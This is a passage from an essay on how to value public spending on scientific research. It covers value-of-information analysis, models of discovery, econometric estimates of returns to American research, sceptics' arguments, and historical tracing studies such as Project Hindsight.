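| Outcome | Probability | Benefit ($ million) | Delay | Share that would have come anyway | Adds to the total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 90% | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| A better instrument | 8% | 100 | 10 years | 50% | 3.0 |
| A new industry | 2% | 2,000 | 30 years | 80% | 3.3 |

The benefits come to $6.3 million, so the project has a net expected value of $1.3 million. But if 90% of the new industry, rather than 80%, would have come anyway, the net value falls to about −$0.4 million. Few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 90% is right.

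The opening section described a discovery that another laboratory would have made five years later. If the discovery's yearly benefit lasts indefinitely, the discount rate determines what share of its value the project deserves credit for. At a discount rate of 3%, the same benefits starting five years later are worth 86% as much, so the project deserves credit for only 14% of the discovery's value. At 7%, the delay reduces the value more, so the project deserves credit for 29%. A higher discount rate shrinks the present value of a distant benefit but increases the share credited to the project for bringing it forward.

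The costs that come after a discovery are easy to leave out. Nelson gives the example of Frank Whittle, a British air force officer whose small company spent about $100,000 between 1936 and mid-1939 to show that his jet engine design could work. Making the engine fit for service cost many times as much and took until after the war. Dividing the whole value of jet travel by $100,000 would give a huge but meaningless return on Whittle's research, because it would ignore those later costs.

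### Knowledge as help with a decision

The formula takes each benefit as given. Value-of-information analysis, which Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa helped popularise in the 1960s, derives the benefit from the choices the knowledge would improve. It values a finding by how much better people can expect to choose with it than without it.

Suppose a health service has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A yields a benefit of 100 for certain. Treatment B has a 0.2 probability of working, and yields 300 if it works and nothing otherwise. The expected value of B is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so without research the service picks A and gets 100.

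Now suppose that research could establish for certain whether B works. There is a 20% chance that it will find that B works, in which case the service picks B and gets 300. Otherwise it picks A and gets 100. Before the research begins, the service can expect

0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140.

The research is therefore worth at most 140 − 100 = 40. If it costs 30, the service should pay for it, and if it costs 50, the service should just use A. The research has an 80% chance of changing nothing, and all of its value comes from the 20% chance of gaining an extra 200.

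Real studies can give wrong results. Suppose a study gives a favourable result 80% of the time if B works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a favourable result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. After a favourable result, the probability that B works rises to 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds, so B's expected value is 200 and the service picks it. After an unfavourable result, the probability falls to about 5%, and the service stays with A. The expected value with the study is therefore 0.24 × 200 + 0.76 × 100 = 124, so the study is worth 24.

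A worse study might give a favourable result 60% of the time if B works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then raises the probability that B works from 20% to 27%. But the service should switch to B only if that probability is above one third, because only then is B worth more than 100, so it will pick A whatever the study finds.

| Study | Chance of a favourable result | Chance that B works after a favourable result | Expected benefit | Worth of the study |
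|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 | – |
| Perfect | 20% | 100% | 140 | 40 |
| Good | 24% | 67% | 124 | 24 |
| Poor | 44% | 27% | 100 | 0 |

The service would learn something about B from the poor study, but the study is worth nothing here because its result can't change the choice. The value of research also depends on the starting odds. If B had a one-in-three chance of working, the two treatments would look equally good and perfect research would be worth about 67. At a 90% chance, it would be worth only 10. Research is worth most when the choice is close and a mistake would do a lot of harm.

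Many people can use a finding at once, so its value is the sum of what it adds to each decision it improves. If 50 health services face this choice independently, perfect research is worth up to 2,000 to them together, but none of them would pay more than 40 for it alone, which is the problem Nelson and Arrow described.

The Americans who built the atomic bomb faced a decision of this kind in 1942, when they had five possible ways to make the material for it. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, told Vannevar Bush that all five looked about equally promising, but that one might be ready six months or a year before another. Dropping any of them could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders paid to develop several because they thought losing a year would be far worse than the expense of extra plants. The first to produce appreciable quantities was the electromagnetic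 method, which, according to Nelson, had looked relatively unpromising early on.

### Good's theorem

In the examples, no study was worth less than zero before subtracting its cost. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that this holds generally. Free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

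The proof is short. Let *a* stand for an available action and *e* for a possible result of looking at the evidence. An agent who doesn't look must choose one action for all cases, and the best she can expect is

max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × E[utility of *a*, given *e*].

An agent who looks can choose a different action after each result, so she can expect

Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of E[utility of *a*, given *e*].

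The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because the agent who looks at the evidence could always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if no single action is best for every possible finding.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The information costs nothing, in money or in time.
- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
- She revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, as in the calculation for the imperfect study, and knows that she will go on doing so.
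- Looking does not in itself change the state of the world, the actions open to her or how good the outcomes are.

The last condition often fails. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease may prefer not to know whether she has the gene, because knowing would itself make her life worse. A rival may change his plans when he learns that someone has looked at the information. Publication also breaks the condition, because it gives the information to everyone, including people who would use it to do harm.

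Good's theorem also applies only to what the agent can expect in advance. With the good study above, there is an 8% chance that B doesn't work but the result is favourable. In that case the service gives up a guaranteed 100 and gets nothing. It would have been better off without the study, although it was right to use it.

The theorem's most important condition for science funding is that the information is free. The theorem is a good reason to read existing research, and it fits Arrow's view that existing knowledge should be available without charge. It doesn't show that anyone should pay for more research, since even a small cost can exceed the value the results would add to later decisions.

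### When no decision is in view

Value-of-information analysis needs a list of possible actions, a list of ways the world might be, and a value for each combination. A health service can supply these for a drug trial, but an astronomer who wants to measure the expansion of the universe can't, because nobody is waiting to act on the answer. If the analyst lists only today's decisions, the measurement has no practical value. The same approach would have undervalued much of past science, which helped with decisions that did not yet exist when the research was done.

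When Carothers started work, nobody at Du Pont was weighing nylon against other options. Even inventors of practical devices have trouble foreseeing how their inventions will be used. Whittle could suggest only one immediate use for his jet engine, in long-range mail planes.

In 1879, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a mathematical theory of how best to spend research money. In it, a scientist divides a budget so that the last dollar spent on each problem yields the same reduction in error, weighted by usefulness. A review of *Science Bought and Sold* objects that the numbers this requires don't exist, because errors in different sciences have no common scale and usually nobody can foresee what advances a science will make.

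Nelson came to a similar view. He wrote in 2006 that he and Arrow, in their early papers, had not fully understood the problem with treating the uncertainties of research as well-behaved probabilities. Often the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded", so they could hardly have given it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

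An analyst can always add an outcome labelled "something nobody has thought of" to the formula. This is better than leaving it out, which amounts to giving it a value of zero. But the analyst can't work out this outcome's probability or benefit from the project itself, and for basic science it may account for most of the total expected value.

Nelson found that companies in the 1950s seldom used formal rules to set their research budgets, even though they had money at stake. In a 1948 survey, about a quarter of the companies that replied said they tried to keep research at a fairly constant percentage of sales, often 1.5%. Most of the others mentioned a mixture of influences, such as profits and what competitors were doing. This suggests that companies, as well as governments, have difficulty calculating the expected value of research, though it doesn't show that calculation is useless, since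 the companies may have been managing badly.

The difficulty is smaller for use-inspired research. Nelson points out that most modern science, including most university science, belongs to fields such as cancer research and materials science that exist partly to solve practical problems. A researcher studying how tumours spread can at least name the kinds of treatment decisions that the findings might affect.

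### Valuing answers by their distance from what is known

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Carnehl and Schneider (2025) handle the lack of specific decisions by assuming that any question might matter to somebody and that all questions matter equally. They then work out how much answering one question helps with the questions around it.

They place all questions on a line, with similar questions close together. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that wanders further from its starting point the longer it runs. Knowing one answer therefore gives a good idea of nearby answers and a poor idea of distant ones. When the known answers all lie on one side of a question, the variance of the best guess, which measures its uncertainty, equals the distance to the nearest known answer. When the question lies between two known answers a distance *d* apart, and is *x* away from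 one of them, the variance is smaller, at *x*(*d* − *x*)/*d*.

Society can act on its best guess about each question or do nothing. Doing nothing yields 0, and acting yields 1 − variance/*q*, where *q* is society's tolerance of error. If *q* is 1, society acts only where the variance is below 1. The total value of knowledge is the sum of these gains over the whole line.

Now suppose that a researcher answers a question at distance *d* beyond the edge of what is known. This creates a new gap in which society can use the answers at both ends. If *d* is no more than 4, the gains over the gap add up to

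*d* − *d*²/6.

The first term grows because a longer gap contains more questions. The second is subtracted because the guesses in a longer gap are worse. Beyond 4, society stops acting on the questions in the middle, and the formula gains a further term. The results are as follows:

| Distance of the new answer from existing knowledge | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
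| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.08 |

A discovery is worth most at a distance of 3. A closer one adds little that society couldn't have guessed, and a very distant one is worth only 1 because it helps only with the questions immediately around it. Filling an existing gap can be worth more, with an answer in the middle of a gap of length 6 worth about 1.85.

Carnehl and Schneider then add the cost of research. A researcher searches a range around the best guess and fails if the answer lies outside it. For a given chance of success, the cost rises in proportion to the variance, so more distant questions cost more. When researchers go beyond the edge of knowledge and weigh this cost against the immediate value of a discovery, they choose questions at a distance of less than 3. This is sensible for each of them, but it ignores how a more distant answer would help later researchers.

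Carnehl and Schneider use this to argue for "moonshots", research on questions further from existing knowledge than would be best in the short run. Suppose one researcher answers a question at a distance of 6 and the next answers the one at 3. With the answer at 6 known, the variance at 3 is 1.5 instead of 3, so the second researcher can have the same chance of success at half the cost. The moonshot is expensive and brings little benefit initially, but they find it worthwhile if society is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high.

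Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, removes the cost of research from the model, considers two periods, and finds that an ideal planner would never leap ahead and then go back to fill the gap. In the example above, two ordinary steps, to 3 and then to 6, are worth 1.50 each. A leap to 6 is worth 1.15, and filling the gap adds 1.85. Both routes end with the same answers and a total value of 3, but the ordinary steps produce more of that value early. The case for moonshots therefore depends on how much they reduce the cost and the failures of later research, and a funder would need evidence of that in the field concerned.

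The model fits some fields better than others. In an earlier version of their paper, Carnehl and Schneider say they have a single mature discipline in mind, and they use structural biology as an example. Proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar shapes, and a public database of more than 150,000 known structures helps researchers predict the rest. It would be much harder to say how far cosmology is from medicine, or to defend the assumption that questions in both matter equally. The model also makes the value of a discovery depend only on where the question lies, not on its answer. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out rare findings that are worth far more than ordinary ones.

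The model also has no dollar figures, so a funder has to get them elsewhere. Arrow thought the best anyone could do was probably to estimate future returns from past ones, then raise spending if the average past return was above what other investments earn and cut it if the average was below. But his own formal rule used the return on the last dollar spent, not the average return.

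## Estimating the average return from past spending on research

Arrow's proposal to judge future spending by past returns requires an estimate of the average past return. Economists first studied single inventions. In 1958 Zvi Griliches calculated that each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn had brought American society at least $7. But few people write case studies of research that failed, so an average of case studies may well be too high. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) avoids this problem by treating all American research, successful or not, as one large project.

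### A year without research

Imagine that the United States stops all research and development for a year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, which has averaged about 2.7% of output, counting public and private money together. But every later advance now arrives a year late. Income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, so from then on it is about 1.8% lower than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1.8% of output every year forever is as bad as losing 0.018 / 0.05 = 36% of one year's output today. The benefit per dollar is therefore

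(*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*) = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3,

where *g* is the growth rate, *r* the discount rate, and *x* / *y* the share of output that goes to research. Growth in the economy raises the saving and the loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio. Dividing 1.8% by 2.7% gives the yearly return, 67%. In other words, a dollar of research adds about 67 cents a year to income from then on.

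The benefit per dollar spent falls from $66.7 at a 1% discount rate to $9.5 at 7% and $6.7 at 10%, but it exceeds the cost at all three rates.

The method has a big advantage over adding up the returns from individual inventions. Total spending includes failed projects and duplicated work, and total output includes spillovers but cancels out sales that one company merely took from another. The method also doesn't require tracing particular discoveries to particular products.

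### Assumptions behind the 67%

The calculation credits research with all the growth in income per person. Jones and Summers take this assumption from growth theory, in which income per person stops rising without new ideas, and new ideas come from deliberate investment. They do not show from data that growth would have stopped without research. Some improvements seem to cost nothing. An ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, for example, became more productive without any formal investment, apparently because its workers got better at the job.

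The estimated return is proportional to the share of growth that research causes. If research causes half of growth, the benefit falls from $13.3 to $6.7 per dollar spent. At a 5% discount rate, research would still cover its cost if it caused only 7.5% of growth.

Jones and Summers make several adjustments to the basic figure, one at a time:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar at 5% | Yearly return |
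|---|---|---|
| None | $13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 | 16% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 | 11% |
| Capital gets credit for a third of growth | $8.9 | 44% |
| Net business investment counts as a cost | $5.3 | 27% |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.0 | 20% |
| Health research, at 20% of the total, comes off the cost | $16.7 | 83% |
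| The value of longer lives counts as a benefit | $15.8 to $31.9 | 79% to 159% |

Companies usually bring a product to market within a few years of the research, while academic research may take about 20 years to affect an industry's productivity. Jones and Summers put the average delay for the American mix of research at about 6.5 years. The table's estimates for delayed returns are lower than they need to be, because they discount the waiting time at 5% without accounting for income growth during the wait. With a 5% discount rate throughout, the paper's formula gives about $7.0 for a 20-year delay.

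Including capital investment changes the estimate more. A better microprocessor design is useful only once the chips and the machines that use them have been built. If most new ideas work this way, the calculation should include the cost of the equipment. All the investment that raises capital per person comes to about 6.3% of output a year. Adding research brings the total to 9%, and the benefit falls to $4.0 per dollar spent. This is the combined return on research and equipment, and the calculation doesn't separate their contributions.

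Accounting for health raises the estimated return. Output statistics largely miss the value of living longer, so the basic calculation includes the cost of medical research but leaves out much of its benefit. Jones and Summers either remove health research from the cost or add the value of longer lives to the benefit, and they call the second set of estimates especially speculative. In those estimates, they credit research with gains from clean water and anti-smoking campaigns, on the grounds that these relied on the germ theory of disease and on studies of tobacco. That is reasonable, but the gains from clean water also required spending on pipes.

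Jones and Summers conservatively estimate a return of about $5 per dollar spent and say it is difficult to get below $4. These figures hold only if growth depends on the investments Jones and Summers count. If half of growth would have come without any of those investments, the $4.0 in the table becomes $2.0. They also leave out most of the cost of educating a workforce that can use new technology. And output is a poor measure of the harm from new technology, so the economist Matt Clancy has tried to subtract that harm in his own estimate.

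### Using budget changes to isolate the cause

American productivity growth and public investment in research both slowed after the late 1960s. The research slowdown may have caused the productivity slowdown, but public construction and businesses' own research slowed too. The causation could also run the other way, because a weak economy can lead Congress to cut research budgets.

Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), looked for budget changes that were unrelated to the state of the economy. They examined five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF. Between 1947 and 2019 they found 257 cases in which an agency's research budget rose by at least 5% in a year or fell by at least 2.5%, after inflation. For each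 case they read budget documents, presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to find out why the budget changed. They classed 46 of the changes as responses to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus, and excluded them. The rest were made for other reasons, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and the Human Genome Project.

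Congress created NASA for reasons unrelated to how it expected the economy to do over the following decade. If productivity regularly rises some years after budget increases of this kind, the research is a likely cause. It is harder to rule out that Congress funds a field because a promising technology is already on its way and would have raised productivity anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore control for earlier productivity, existing research, and share prices in high-tech, manufacturing and health companies. Share prices are useful here because investors often notice promising technology early, though they are probably worse at noticing promising basic science.

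Productivity does not change for several years after an increase in non-defence research, then climbs. After 15 years, it is about 0.2% higher for every 1% added to the government's research capital (its accumulated research spending minus depreciation). Other changes come in a plausible order, with the number of researchers rising after about three years and new science doctorates and valuable patents after about seven.

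Part of the gain comes from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments build in the same years. Without that part, 1% more research capital raises output by about 0.11%. Government research capital averages about 6% of output, so each extra dollar of it adds about $1.80 (0.11 / 0.06) to output every year. Across the more reliable versions of the calculation, the yearly return on non-defence research ranges from 140% to 210%.

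That figure is not directly comparable with the 67% from Jones and Summers, though it is two or three times as large. Jones and Summers treat the gains from research as permanent, while Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research capital loses about 16% of its value a year, so the government must keep paying to maintain it. At a discount rate of 7%, Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate of 171% implies a return of 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.4 per dollar spent, compared with $9.5 for Jones and Summers at the same rate. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for non-defence research is $7.6.

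Fieldhouse and Mertens find no comparable gain from defence research. Their long-run estimates for it are sometimes negative and sometimes positive, and they call the results inconclusive because the estimates are so imprecise. Secrecy may keep military discoveries from reaching civilian companies. Defence money also pays for different work. At the peak of a defence increase, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar goes to development, while a non-defence increase puts up to 32 cents of each extra dollar into basic research. Military research can also have large civilian uses, as it did with radar and jet engines, but the benefits may take longer to appear than the 15 years the study follows.

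The non-defence result depends heavily on the space race, because NASA accounts for most of the extra dollars. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, their direct estimate of the return falls only from 171% to 160%, but the margin of error widens from 107–222% to 62–401%. In a version that also separates defence from non-defence research, the margin becomes too wide to be useful. Leaving out the years around 1960 weakens the evidence too. The results hardly change when they put the 46 excluded budget changes back in, so short-run economic conditions were probably not distorting the estimates much to begin with.

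This is much better evidence of causation than the calculation for the whole economy. It makes a return of zero on non-defence research hard to believe, though the exact percentage is less reliable.

### Gains in other countries

All these figures count only gains in the United States. In July 2026, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, used the same budget changes to look for effects on productivity in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019. An increase in American research budgets equal to 1% of federal research capital raised foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. (The two studies scale the budget increases differently, so this does not mean that foreigners gain five times as much as Americans.)

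The gains were largest in countries that never joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In these non-members, productivity rose by as much as 1.8%, while in the OECD's older members the rise peaked at 0.7% and then faded. De Souza and colleagues suggest that poorer countries benefit by importing machinery, medicines and software that already contain the new knowledge. If the main benefit came from reading American papers, countries with many scientists of their own should have gained most. Poorer countries also have less old equipment to replace. Countries with few landlines, for example, went straight to mobile phones.

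They estimate that the worldwide return on non-defence research is about twice the American return, after weighting countries by the size of their economies and discounting later gains. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. All 69 countries experienced the same American budget changes in the same years, so they provide far fewer than 69 independent tests. They acknowledge that their margins of error do not allow for shocks that hit many countries at once.

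By their estimate, an American government that counts only American gains will miss about half the benefit. The estimate also gives small countries an uncomfortable reason to spend less on research, since they can get much of the benefit of other countries' research.

### The case that growth does not need public science

Kealey's case against public funding starts from the history of economic growth. Britain industrialised first with little state support for research, while France, whose government paid for much more, lagged behind. The United States overtook Britain before its federal government spent much on science outside agriculture and defence. Kealey also thinks public money displaces private money, so a country that spends more on public research may not get much more research.

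The growth figures give this argument some support. According to figures that Jones and Summers cite, American income per person grew 25-fold between 1820 and about 2010, or about 1.7% a year. Their long-run growth rate for the period of organised research is 1.8%. Large-scale federal funding of science began only in the Second World War, and it is hard to see any sign of it in the two rates.

The science writer Matt Ridley, in *The Myth of Basic Science* (2015), adds that people often credit science for technology that came first. Steam engines, for example, preceded the theory of thermodynamics and gave physicists something to explain. Ridley also points out that several people independently invented the light bulb and other devices. If someone else would soon have made most advances anyway, then most of the benefit would have arrived without any particular grant, and a calculation that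 credits research with all growth greatly overstates the return.

Both writers cite an OECD study, *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries* (2003), which compared growth across rich countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. Countries where businesses did more research tended to grow faster, but research in other institutions, mainly public ones, had a negative estimated effect on growth. The OECD observed that, taken at face value, this suggested public research was drawing resources away from private use. Ridley also cites a 2007 review by Leo Sveikauskas of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put the social return on privately financed research at about 65% and the return on many kinds of publicly financed research near zero.

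The steady growth rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Jones and Summers cite several studies which find that it takes more and more research to keep productivity growing at the same pace. If so, the extra research after 1945 may have kept growth from slowing. Kealey would also expect a constant rate, so the steady rate is consistent with both views. But if ideas are getting harder to find, the case for further public funding is weaker too, because the next dollar will probably buy less than past dollars did.

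The history of single countries has another weakness as evidence. Nineteenth-century Americans used European science, as Bush said, and De Souza and colleagues' results suggest that countries still gain a great deal from research they did not pay for. So even if one country can do without funding much science itself, the world may not be able to.

The OECD called its negative result surprising and warned that public research may produce basic knowledge whose benefits come late and are hard to detect in a comparison of this kind. Fieldhouse and Mertens's findings make that explanation more convincing. They find no effect on productivity for several years, and they cannot establish an effect from defence research, so a study that looked for quick effects and mixed defence with everything else could easily miss the gain. The OECD also sorted research by who carried it out. Businesses carry out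 much of the research that the American government pays for, and a comparison like the OECD's counts that work as business research.

The American evidence goes against Kealey's claim that public research funding displaces private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that an extra dollar of federal non-defence research capital goes with up to 20 cents more private research capital. De Souza and colleagues find that private research in other rich countries rises as well.

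Ridley's point about inventions that would have come anyway is the hardest to answer. Jones and Summers cannot answer it, because their method assumes that there would be no growth without research. Fieldhouse and Mertens partly can, because they find that productivity differs after larger and smaller budgets. But they follow each budget change for only 15 years. If a discovery would have come anyway in year 20, their estimate correctly counts the gains from having it early, but it can't show when those gains would have ended.

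### Why earlier estimates disagree

A sceptic can also point out that the published estimates Jones and Summers review vary widely. Studies of companies usually put the private return on research at 20% to 30% a year, but their estimates of the additional gains to other companies range from little or none to large. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues estimated a social return of 55%, using changes in tax incentives that made research cheaper for some American companies than for others. For whole countries, David Coe and Elhanan Helpman reported in 1995 that research returned 123% in the seven largest rich economies and 85% in 15 others. Later studies with similar methods have found modest to very large returns.

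Estimates of the return on research differ in whose gains they include. One covers gains to companies in the same industry, while another is meant to cover gains to everyone. Most studies of companies assume that research produces returns quickly, which leaves out nearly all the benefits of basic science. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in these studies, because a company that is already growing can afford more research, and a promising new technology can raise both research and productivity across an industry.

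Nearly all the estimates are positive and most are high. This is some evidence that the average return is high, but it would be stronger if the studies didn't share the same weaknesses. The tax study and the work on federal budgets are more persuasive than most because both use a change in research spending that had an identifiable outside cause.

### The next dollar, basic research and single fields

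A legislature deciding on a 20% cut needs to know the marginal return. Jones and Summers estimate it using a growth model with two unknowns: how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones, and how much extra researchers add at a given time. The observed growth rate limits which combinations of the two are possible. If past discoveries make later ones much easier, and growth is still only 1.8%, then today's extra researchers can't be adding much.

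Across the range Jones and Summers consider, the marginal benefit is $3.7 to $11.4 per dollar, compared with an average of $13.3. In the least favourable case, doubling the research effort would raise the output of new ideas by only 17%. Even then, the next dollar would be worth spending if the other assumptions behind the $13.3 hold. Jones and Summers also doubt that funders can predict which projects will succeed. If funders can't, the marginal return would stay close to the average. They cite a venture capital firm whose partners' initial scores for start-ups were almost unrelated to how well the start-ups later did.

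The estimate from Fieldhouse and Mertens is closer to a marginal return, because it comes from changes in budgets. But it is an average over more than 70 years, and they warn that returns may be different now. On their assumptions, the return also falls as government research capital grows. If that capital were 12% of output instead of 6%, an extra dollar of it would add about 90 cents a year to output instead of $1.80.

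Estimates of past returns can help with budget choices. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, estimate that fully funding the research increases that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. They also find that defence bore most of the cuts to federal research in recent rounds of deficit reduction. Future cuts could do more damage to growth if they fall on non-defence research instead.

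None of these figures is a return on basic research. Jones and Summers cite official figures in which basic research makes up 17% of American research and development, applied research 20% and product development 63%. An overall benefit of $13.3 per dollar fits many possibilities:

| If basic research returns | Everything else must return |
|---|---|
| $0 per dollar | $16.0 per dollar |
| $13.3 per dollar | $13.3 per dollar |
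| $40 per dollar | $7.8 per dollar |

Basic research and other spending can't be added up as separate investments, because the other spending often depends partly on earlier basic research. Even a perfect division of the spending would therefore not show how much of the return came from each.

There is some indirect evidence that basic research earns an above-average return. About 34 cents of each federal non-defence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar, and Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a much higher return on the federal money. They suggest that the larger share of basic research is one reason. But federal agencies also deliberately pass their technology on to companies, and public research tends to open new technical fields. An analyst would need to control for both before attributing the higher return to basic research.

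The averages are even less informative about a single field. Federal non-defence research includes cancer biology, rocket engineering and particle physics. Particle physics is a small part of the spending, so the overall return would be almost the same even if the field had no practical payoff. A physicist who cites the 171% in support of a new collider is relying mainly on returns from other fields. Nor does the average support an opponent's claim that the collider will return nothing.

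### Attempts to get better estimates

The *Research Agenda* (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says that the evidence on federal research produces "wildly different estimates" depending on the method and the data. It names three gaps. Researchers measure what is easy to measure, such as patents, publications and financial returns, but seldom the value of knowledge itself or who benefits. They rarely establish what would have happened without the funding. They also have too little contact with the officials and legislators who need the answers, and who often have to decide before a good study can be finished.

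The second gap matters most for the estimates here, because the counterfactual is the weakest part of Jones and Summers's case and the point Ridley challenges most strongly. The first matters most for fields like cosmology, whose main product does not appear in output statistics. The Federation of American Scientists admits that current methods can only partly solve either problem, and says it wants to give science better tools for making its case. That is a fair aim for a supporter of research, but a funder should be just as interested in studies that find low returns.

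Other organisations are funding new research. The Sloan Foundation's *Call for Letters of Inquiry*, issued with the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and others, invited proposals, due by the end of April 2026, for studies that would narrow the range of estimates and help economists agree. The organisers call the problem the "Griliches Question", after the economist who studied hybrid corn. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, is running a five-year research project on the same question.

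## Tracing useful inventions back to the research behind them

Nobody can isolate basic research's share of the economy-wide return on research. The alternative is to start with a useful invention and trace it back to the discoveries it needed. Advocates of basic science have long done this for individual inventions. Since the 1960s, researchers have also tried it on groups of inventions, and their estimates of how much of the underlying work was basic range from less than 1% to about 70%.

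### What a success story proves

The best-known stories come from Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Flexner recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible". James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had produced and detected them in 1887 and 1888. Neither man cared about practical uses. In Flexner's view, Marconi added the last technical detail and was "inevitable".

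The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which laboratories use to copy DNA, is a favourite modern example. In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park, and they described it in print in 1969. Researchers in Cincinnati isolated its DNA-copying enzyme in 1976. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of PCR in 1983. The method repeatedly heats DNA to separate its two strands, then cools it so that an enzyme can build new ones. The first enzyme Cetus used broke down in the heat, so someone had to add more in every cycle. The enzyme from the Yellowstone bacterium withstood the heat, and by 1988 the Cetus team had published a version of PCR that used it. Good Science Project's *Fundamental Research* points out that in the 1960s nobody, including Brock, knew whether the bacterium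 would be useful.

This story shows that research with no use in view can lead to something valuable, and that a funder who insisted on a foreseeable use would have turned Brock down. But it doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose an advocate can tell ten such stories, each about a discovery worth $100 million, and each project costs $1 million. The same ten stories could have come from 100 projects, in which case the research returned $10 per dollar, or from 10,000 projects, in which case it returned 10 cents.

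Flexner admitted that free research would "waste some precious dollars", but argued that all the waste in bacteriology was nothing compared with what Pasteur, Koch and others had achieved. This is the right comparison because it sets the cost of a whole field against its benefits. But he gave no figures, and he chose a field already known to have succeeded.

A story also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Flexner called Marconi inevitable but did not consider whether Hertz was too. The British physicist Oliver Lodge was producing electromagnetic waves along wires in 1888 when he heard of Hertz's results, so without Hertz the world would probably not have waited long. Brock had near-rivals as well. In 1986 German microbiologists described another heat-loving microbe, from the seabed off the Italian island of Vulcano, and laboratories now use its enzyme for especially accurate copying.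 Without Brock, PCR might have remained laborious for a few more years. (The delay could have been longer, since his work encouraged others to look for life in very hot places.)

Stories with dates give some information about delays. Mousa and Gilbert, in *A Defense of Weird Research*, trace the gene-editing technique CRISPR to odd repeated sequences that Japanese scientists noticed in bacterial DNA in 1987. Spanish researchers recognised the sequences as part of an immune system 18 years later, and others turned them into an editing tool seven years after that. At a 3% discount rate, a 25-year wait cuts the value of a benefit by about half. Such stories are still a biased sample, because they don't yet include discoveries that will take a century to become useful.

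### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Defense Department set out to learn whether its spending on research had improved its weapons. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for anything in each system that its predecessor had lacked, then used files and interviews to trace it back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes 710 of these events.

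The results embarrassed supporters of basic science. In a 1967 paper in *Science*, the project's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected basic research, which they defined as research to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3%, or two events. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem.

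Scientists attacked the study. According to Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, even federal programme officers doubted that it had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The study's design supports these doubts. The teams ignored everything before 1945, although they found that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem. They gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement to a fuse. They also excluded whatever a new weapon shared with its predecessor, including Newton's laws, which both versions of a missile depend on.

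Hindsight's final report acknowledges much of this. It warns against drawing conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge, and it says that people who knew nothing of the theory of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor. It also suggests that a major benefit of undirected research comes through undergraduate education. Engineers learn Maxwell's equations as students and use them for the rest of their careers, but tracing the origins of a particular component would not show this.

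Still, Hindsight is better evidence than its critics allowed for a narrower claim, that a defence official who wants to improve an existing torpedo within ten years should mostly pay for work on its known problems.

### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), from a research institute in Chicago. It covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic materials called ferrites, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. The study has no 20-year limit, and some of its histories go back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895.

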